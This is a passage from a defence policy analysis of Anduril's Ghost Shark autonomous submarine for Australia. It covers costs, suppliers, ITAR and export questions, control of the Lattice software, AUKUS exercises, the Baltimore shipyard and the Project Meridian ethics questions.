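Luckey's defence was that Anduril had already done the hard work, because it had a vehicle with proven depth, power, propulsion and navigation. But that vehicle was the Dive-LD, and Ghost Shark brought new problems. *Anduril's Shane Arnott on Eliminating Design Review Theater* (Forisha, 2026) describes one that Anduril could not solve alone: marine organisms grew on the surfaces that steer the vehicle. Anduril's engineers admitted at a design review that they needed help, and the government's scientists brought in research from across the Asia-Pacific to fix the problem. In Forisha's account, splitting the costs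 equally made that honesty easier. If so, Ghost Shark may have benefited from departing from Luckey's model.

The factory is a better example of Anduril risking its own money. Goodrich told Forbes Australia that he asked his board to start building it 18 months before the production contract, which would be around March 2024, and that he had "a lot of sleepless nights". That August, the government began sharing the cost of preparing for production, contributing A$20.1 million. According to IMPO's *Anduril Ghost Shark Delivered to U.S. as Additional Factory Plans Unfold*, Anduril was to spend significantly more than that. Defence Blog reports that the company later put its own investment in the factory at $60 million, without specifying the currency. Even in Australian dollars, that would be about three times the government's contribution.

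According to GovCon Exec, Anduril's Sydney plant can make Dive-LD as well as Dive-XL, the base design for Ghost Shark. The plant might therefore have been useful to Anduril even without the navy's order.

Goodrich told the parliamentary committee that the government should guarantee companies a "commercial scale contract" if their prototypes succeed, and let them take the loss if they fail. Luckey's product company takes both the risk that a prototype doesn't work and the risk that it works but nobody wants it. Goodrich's proposal would leave companies with only the first risk.

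### What has Australia got out of it?

Defence Ministers said the five-year contract would support around 120 existing jobs and create more than 150 at Anduril Australia, plus another 600 at its suppliers. These forecasts date from the day of the announcement, and the government has not published a count since.

The number of suppliers has barely changed. Goodrich said in 2022 that Anduril was working with more than 41 small and medium-sized Australian companies. Arnott counted 42 in Defense Advancement's *Ghost Shark XL-AUV Prototype Unveiled* in April 2024. Conroy said at the factory opening that there were "more than 40" and that the number was set to grow (*Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening*, 2025). Some of the companies in the 2022 figure may only have been in talks, and the existing suppliers may be selling Anduril much more than before. A hull maker and a bracket maker each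 count as one supplier, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the vehicle is Australian.

Goodrich says most of Ghost Shark is Australian. Anduril has not published a breakdown, but some important parts clearly come from the American parent company, including the ALTIUS drones and the Lattice software. Luckey says more people work on Lattice than on all of Anduril's hardware combined. He likes this arrangement because a dollar spent on Lattice improves about 30 products at once. For Australia, it means the software that runs Ghost Shark is an American product shared with many other customers.

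The fairest description of Ghost Shark is that an Australian team designed a new vehicle from an American starting point. Arnott said in 2024 that it was "designed, engineered and manufactured in Australia" by a team of 121 people. Goodrich exaggerated when he said in Anduril's contract announcement on PRWire that the program "began from scratch" three years earlier. Cowan, in *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV*, describes Ghost Shark as based on Dive-XL, and Anduril itself traces the prototype to its purchase of Dive Technologies.

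The contract is secret, so it is unclear who owns the result. Anduril evidently controls the base design, since it sells Dive-XL to others. Australia may have acquired rights to the parts its money and scientists helped create, especially the payloads.

### Does American law still apply?

Goodrich has suggested that ITAR isn't a problem for Ghost Shark. Australian Defence Magazine (2025) summarises a podcast interview in which he discussed the submarine's "majority Australian share which prevents ITAR issues".

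This is doubtful as a statement of law. ITAR does not exempt a weapon for being mostly foreign, and a single controlled American part can bring the whole weapon under its rules. A separate American rule for less sensitive goods usually exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American content is no more than a quarter of its value, but a product that is only just "majority Australian" could exceed that limit too. Goodrich may have meant that Anduril kept controlled American technology out of the vehicle altogether. That would keep the vehicle outside ITAR, but outsiders can't check whether Anduril did so.

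Australia would need American consent to export a Ghost Shark carrying ALTIUS drones. The Bitcoin Pulse's *Australia and Anduril* (2026) notes that Taiwan bought its ALTIUS drones through the US government's arms sales program. The payload sections help because Australia could offer the vehicle without them. AUKUS has made it easier to move military technology between its three members, but it does not let Australia resell American technology to Japan or Taiwan.

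### Has anyone else bought one?

Neither Anduril nor the Australian government has announced a foreign sale.

The Australian government can also veto foreign sales of Ghost Shark. At the October 2025 press conference, Conroy called it "the crown jewels of autonomy" and said any sale would have to be in the national interest (Defence Ministers). When a reporter asked about Japan, he did not confirm any Japanese interest, but said that Ghost Shark was one of the "future campaigns" of the government's new defence sales office, that many partners were interested and that he had briefed the Trump administration. Army Recognition reports that Japanese observers attended Autonomous Warrior, a 2024 exercise, but countries often send observers to exercises without buying anything.

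Anduril's Sydney facility is unlikely to supply American customers. In September 2025 the company said it was opening a separate facility in the United States for them, but did not say where.

Luckey's arguments also count against Australia as an export base. If Taiwan, Japan and Korea must be able to make weapons at home in a war, they have less reason to import finished ones from Sydney. This may already be happening in Taiwan, the first customer Luckey named in 2022 when he explained what Australia could export. The Bitcoin Pulse, an anonymous blog and a weak source, reports that Taiwan's state weapons developer announced in September 2025 that it would co-produce Dive-LD.

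### Does Australia control Ghost Shark?

Conroy calls Ghost Shark a "sovereign" vehicle. *US company to profit from Ghost Shark contract*, an article in the paper of the CPA (M-L), a communist party, objects that the money goes to an American company, though it grants that Australians designed the vehicle and will build it. It also complains that Anduril has hired from the defence establishment. One recruit was Rear Admiral Peter Quinn, who had spent five years as the navy's head of capability, deciding what the navy would need.

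A more important objection is that a country can build a platform at home and still lack control of it, because it also needs to control the data, the models and the software that connects everything. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia's Fight for Algorithmic Sovereignty* makes this argument about Ghost Bat, Boeing's Australian-built drone aircraft, but it applies at least as well to Lattice. According to The Bitcoin Pulse, no country using Lattice has publicly explained how it would stop using it.

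Some of the unease is about politics. The Nightly put Luckey's support for Donald Trump in the headline of its report on the contract. Brose, Anduril's strategy chief, has described relations with the Trump administration as good "at the level of vibes", according to Baird Maritime. Forbes Australia reports that Luckey and another Trump supporter, Trae Stephens, do most of the company's networking in Washington, while Schimpf and Grimm are Democrats.

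Any American company would have to obey an order to stop exporting to Australia, whatever its founders' politics. Luckey would probably consider that proper, since he thinks foreign policy belongs to elected governments. And if the United States comes to sell its allies weapons but no longer send troops, they have even more reason to worry about the sales stopping.

Goodrich and Conroy have answered mainly by pointing to the factory. Goodrich says that "sovereign production" is under way with Australian workers and suppliers, and that the navy's operators decide how Ghost Shark develops. Conroy adds that the government has a say in every export. These are real advantages. In a crisis, Australia would have the vehicles, the machine tools and the people who know how to use them, none of which it would have if Anduril built Ghost Shark in California.

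But neither man has explained what would happen to the software. Goodrich promises "evergreening", meaning constant upgrades without extra cost or new contracts, and he told SLDinfo that Ghost Shark would change every year. If the updates stopped, a Ghost Shark would probably keep working with the version it had, but it would gradually become less effective as defences against it improved.

In November 2025 Anduril and EDGE, a weapons group owned by the United Arab Emirates, announced an alliance to produce Omen, a drone that takes off vertically. The Bitcoin Pulse reports that Anduril committed US$850 million and EDGE about US$200 million, with a first order of 50 aircraft. The Emirates therefore has a state company in the production partnership, while Australia shared the cost of development and left production to Anduril's subsidiary. That may give the Emirates more influence over the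 factory, but it still depends on American software because Omen uses Lattice too.

Ghost Shark still gives Australia much more control than the Virginia-class submarines, which American shipyards build. How much more depends largely on whether Australia has Lattice's source code and the right to change it. Software buyers often arrange for a third party to hold a copy of the source code and release it to them if the supplier stops supporting the software. The Australian government has not said whether it has such an agreement with Anduril.

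## What part does Anduril play in AUKUS?

Anduril, an American company, builds Ghost Shark for the Australian navy, but Australia signed the contracts on its own, outside AUKUS. When the first prototype appeared in April 2024, Defense One reported that it was not formally part of AUKUS. Brose thought it might be someday, and said the American and Australian governments were already talking, largely without Anduril.

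Ghost Shark is still an Australian purchase, but Anduril has since become involved in both AUKUS pillars. Ghost Shark takes part in Pillar II exercises, and the company plans to make sections of the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia wants under Pillar I.

### How did Ghost Shark get into Pillar II?

Anduril got into AUKUS through Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises in which the three countries try out uncrewed vessels together. The exercises aim to help their forces work together better, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *'Maritime Big Play' in Pacific Demonstrates AUKUS Partner Compatibility* (2024). Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems* reports that in October 2024 the partners showed that they could control each other's vehicles from far away. They also tested acoustic modems, which send data through water as sound. Engineers can reprogram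 these modems to change their signal, which helps vehicles from three navies exchange data.

The partners went further in 2025 at Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. Britain contributed its own XL-AUV, which stayed in the United Kingdom. Australia, working from Jervis Bay, south of Sydney, handed control of the vehicle's mission back to Britain. The handover showed that the two navies had a common way of giving a vehicle orders. The distance was a smaller achievement, because satellites and cables can carry commands between continents and the hard part is still the last stretch through seawater.

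Ghost Shark was probably there too. At the October 2025 press conference that Defence Ministers published, Conroy said a Ghost Shark had worked with British and American "assets" at the latest Maritime Big Play. He did not say which assets or what they did together.

Australia also led an exercise on its own east coast, where more than 200 people from the three countries tested about 30 systems and companies adapted their equipment during the trials (Australian Department of Defence, *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play*, 2026). In July 2026, Australian and American teams practised protecting undersea infrastructure off Hawaii during the RIMPAC exercise, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026).

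The most important step came in May 2026, when the AUKUS defence ministers chose payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, and the systems that support them, as the first "signature project" of Pillar II. Australia buys the Ghost Shark vehicle, but developing payloads for it is now AUKUS work. If the partners agree on common fittings, Ghost Shark could eventually carry British or American payloads, and British and American vehicles could carry Australian ones.

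The next Maritime Big Play ran near San Diego from 5 to 25 October 2026. The US Pacific Fleet, the Marine Corps and a US Navy research centre hosted it, and the US Navy promised demonstrations with live weapons, according to Luck. Australia had developed payloads for Ghost Shark, for the Bluebottle surveillance boat and for Speartooth, a smaller Australian uncrewed submarine. The government said that "some" of them would take part, but not which ones.

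The AUKUS partners' plans for 2026 include a shared approach to the software that commands uncrewed vessels, according to Ocean News' *AUKUS Nations to Build on Uncrewed and Autonomous Technology Successes from 2025*. Anduril has a lot at stake because its Lattice software does the same kind of job. Anduril would become very hard to replace if the three navies settled on Lattice, while Australia would depend on the company less if they chose a system that Anduril doesn't own.

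Breaking Defense's *DIU, Navy tap Anduril to prototype Dive-XL autonomous submarine* (2026) reports that the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that tries out commercial technology, picked Anduril's Dive-XL for a prototype project. Anduril had four months from the contract award to demonstrate a long-range mission. The project is outside AUKUS, but if it led to an order, two of the three partners would operate very similar submarines and could share payloads more easily.

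### What will Anduril build in Baltimore?

On 6 October 2026, while the San Diego exercise was under way, President Trump announced that Anduril would build a shipyard called Arsenal-2 at Sparrows Point, near Baltimore. Anduril is to invest US$3.7 billion, and the US Navy awarded it a contract worth up to US$2.9 billion, with payments that depend on what the yard produces. Anduril adds the two sums and calls the total a US$6.6 billion investment in its press release, which appears in Seapower Magazine's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (2026). That total may overstate the new money, since the navy's payments could repay part of what Anduril spends.

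The release also says that Anduril, "not the taxpayer", takes most of the risk. This sounds like the self-funding model that Luckey recommends, but the project also involves considerable public support. *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Maryland is offering incentives worth up to 13 percent of the private investment. That would be about US$480 million. *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* (Williams, 2026) reports that Trump said the federal government would have a stake of roughly 40 percent in the yard. It is unclear how that stake fits with Anduril's description of the US$3.7 billion as private capital.

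Anduril will make parts and large sections of Virginia-class submarines, but not whole boats, and send them to General Dynamics Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, the two yards that assemble the submarines. The largest sections could be something like a complete bow with its sensors and torpedo tubes. Brose told reporters that a plant in California would start with simpler components such as torpedo tubes (Harper, 2026, *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*). The Baltimore yard should begin operating in 2030 and then expand.

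Brose wants to break complex jobs that very skilled workers do now into simpler ones that more people can learn. Luckey's idea of building submarines in car factories is similar, but it was much easier to try with Ghost Shark because Anduril could choose a hull that is simple to build. Anduril cannot redesign the Virginia class, so it can only change how people do the work.

### Does the yard make Australia's submarines safer?

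Australia plans to build nuclear-powered submarines in Adelaide to a design it shares with Britain, but the first won't be ready until the early 2040s. Until then, it is relying on Virginia-class submarines from the United States. The 2023 plan was for three, and GovConExec's *Australia, Anduril Ink $1.1B Ghost Shark Undersea Drone Deal* gives 2032 as the expected date for the first. Two of the three are already in service with the US Navy, which doesn't have enough for itself.

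In an interview for *Anduril says new shipyard derisks AUKUS* (Blenkin, 2026), Goodrich explained why he thinks the Baltimore shipyard helps. He said American yards produce about 1.33 attack submarines a year, but AUKUS needs 2.3. Two would be for the US Navy, and the other 0.3 would replace the submarines it sells to Australia. Goodrich says a new yard "significantly de-risks" the sale for both countries because it would let more work happen at the same time.

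The dates are a problem for this argument. From 2027 to 2031, American yards would deliver six or seven boats at the current rate, and 11 or 12 at the rate Goodrich says AUKUS needs. That shortfall of about five boats is more than Australia plans to buy, and most of it would build up before Baltimore opened. Recent Virginia-class submarines have also taken seven years or more from the start of construction to delivery, so sections from Baltimore's first years would mostly go into boats that join the fleet in the mid-2030s or later, too late for the first Australian one. The California plant could help earlier, but only if torpedo tubes and similar parts are delaying a boat.

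The U.S. Navy is putting US$900 million into another factory for Virginia-class submarine parts, which Hadrian will run in Alabama. John Phelan, then navy secretary, called it the first of three facilities for "the most critical bottlenecks" in shipbuilding. So Anduril is one of several companies working on a real problem.

More parts will not remove the other limits. Electric Boat and Newport News still have to assemble and test every submarine, and both are building the Columbia class, which will carry American nuclear missiles and has priority. All these projects need welders, pipefitters and inspectors, who are already scarce. Anduril expects to create 3,100 jobs in Baltimore and may compete with the assembly yards for workers, unless its tasks prove simple enough for people with less experience.

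Repairs matter as well, because neither navy can use a submarine that is waiting for a dock. Peter Briggs, a retired Australian rear admiral and submariner who is critical of the plan, says more than 18 of 48 American attack submarines are idle. His article appears in *no subs yet?* (2026), a post on the blog Your Democracy, which is a weak source, but long repair delays in the American fleet are well known. Faster repairs could make boats available to Australia sooner than a shipyard that opens in 2030.

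Even if production recovers, the United States can still refuse to transfer the submarines. Under a law Congress passed in December 2023, the president must certify at least 270 days before a transfer that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities and is consistent with American foreign policy and security interests. For a boat due in 2032, this decision will most likely fall to the winner of the 2028 presidential election. In October 2025, Conroy responded to a question about delays by quoting Trump's assurance that AUKUS was going "full steam ahead", but Trump's successor does not have to honour it.

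The best argument for Goodrich's view is that the next president will look at the submarines under construction as well as those in service, and that it would be easier to give up an old boat while a new yard is visibly increasing production. This is reasonable, especially for the second and third boats, but "significantly" is too strong for the first.

Goodrich also has a commercial interest in the claim. The US Navy wants two new submarines a year for itself, so Anduril could sell parts to the Navy even if Australia never received a submarine. Goodrich told Blenkin that the company was talking to the Australian government about using some of the same methods in Adelaide.

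### What has Luckey said about AUKUS?

Luckey has said far less about AUKUS than Goodrich has. Brose and Goodrich, rather than Luckey, explained the Baltimore yard, and Goodrich claimed that it protects Australia's submarines.

Luckey's most relevant comments are still from August 2022, when he said that Ghost Shark could only ease the submarine gap and that navies would continue to need crewed boats. These comments are compatible with Pillar I, but they aren't an endorsement of its price or timetable, which Australia didn't announce until March 2023.

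### Project Meridian

Luckey was personally involved in a controversy over the Baltimore deal. About a week before the announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons, and gave Luckey and Elon Musk roles in it. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, point out that Anduril and Musk's company SpaceX could benefit from the study's recommendations. Within days of the launch, Anduril had a contract worth up to US$2.9 billion. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon's response was "There's really nothing to see here."

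The timing of the appointment is poor evidence that it led to the contract, even though it looks bad. Brose and Goodrich both say that work on the shipyard had been going on for about two years. Neither is neutral, but their account is plausible because a yard of this size takes more than a week to plan.

The worry about the study itself is more serious, because it covers the kind of weapon Anduril sells, including uncrewed submarines, and a recommendation to buy more of them could be worth a great deal to the company. The Pentagon's one-line reply doesn't address this. A better reply would explain which discussions Luckey has to stay out of and who checks that he does. The problem remains even if elected governments make the decisions, as Luckey recommends, because an adviser can influence what the decision-makers read.

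Critics have also scrutinized Donald Trump Jr.'s ties to 1789 Capital, a venture fund that has invested in Anduril, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Awards $2.9B Navy Contract to Anduril* (2026). These ties give outsiders a reason to want the Navy contract's terms made public, but they don't show that it was awarded improperly.

### Could Australia keep the drones and drop the submarines?

In Australia, the argument over AUKUS is mostly about Pillar I. On 4 November 2026 Peter Garrett, a former Labor minister and the singer of Midnight Oil, presented the report of the AUKUS Public Inquiry, funded by private citizens. The report called AUKUS the "worst, riskiest and most costly" of defence decisions. A month later Vince Hooper replied in *Unbundle AUKUS*, an article in Independent Australia, that the critics were "right about the submarines and wrong about the rest". Hooper wants Australia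 to separate the pillars, keep the drones and "fix the boats".

Ghost Shark would in principle be easy to separate from AUKUS, because the order does not depend on it. But Australia would still need American cooperation on the Lattice software, the ALTIUS drones and the joint payload project. An American government angry about losing the submarine deal could make that cooperation harder.

The nuclear-powered submarine program is much larger than the uncrewed one. The government plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over ten years on uncrewed undersea systems, according to the release that Luck reprints, and the A$1.7 billion for Ghost Shark is part of that. The estimate for the nuclear-powered submarines is A$368 billion, which The Point's *Sub-par* (2026) calls a "gamble" in its headline. Spread evenly over three decades, that is about A$12 billion a year, or roughly 20 times the yearly average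 for the uncrewed systems. Real spending will be uneven, but cancelling the submarines would free much more money than the drones now cost.

Dropping the nuclear-powered boats would also leave Australia with an ageing Collins fleet and no replacement on order. Ghost Shark can't fill that gap, and a new conventional submarine would take years to order and build too. Anyone who wants to drop them therefore has to say what Australia should buy instead and when it would arrive.

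The government says it needs both crewed and uncrewed submarines. Hammond said in October 2025 that crewed submarines are "exquisite" but slow to build, while uncrewed ones can operate in swarms alongside them, so the navy should "play to the strengths" of each. Conroy added that AUKUS had met every milestone so far and that the USS Vermont had just arrived in Western Australia for maintenance. The maintenance work is useful practice for Australian workers, but it is little evidence of whether the US Navy will have a submarine to spare in 2032.

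In *Undersea power* (2026), a paper from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen propose a different test for AUKUS. They see nuclear-powered submarines as the centrepiece, but think Australians should judge AUKUS by whether it leaves the country more capable than it would have been without it, counting people, industry and knowledge of the seabed as well as submarines. They want the government to publish a capability report so that parliament can judge this long before the first submarine arrives.

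Such a report would be valuable, especially for a program as secretive as Ghost Shark. But a fair comparison has to include what else Australia could have bought with the money, and delivery dates matter more than Blaxland and Rosengreen acknowledge, because the Collins boats are wearing out. The government's case for a mixed fleet also depends on the crewed submarines being delivered. If the next American president refuses to sell them, Australia will have dozens of Ghost Sharks and only the old Collins boats to operate with them.
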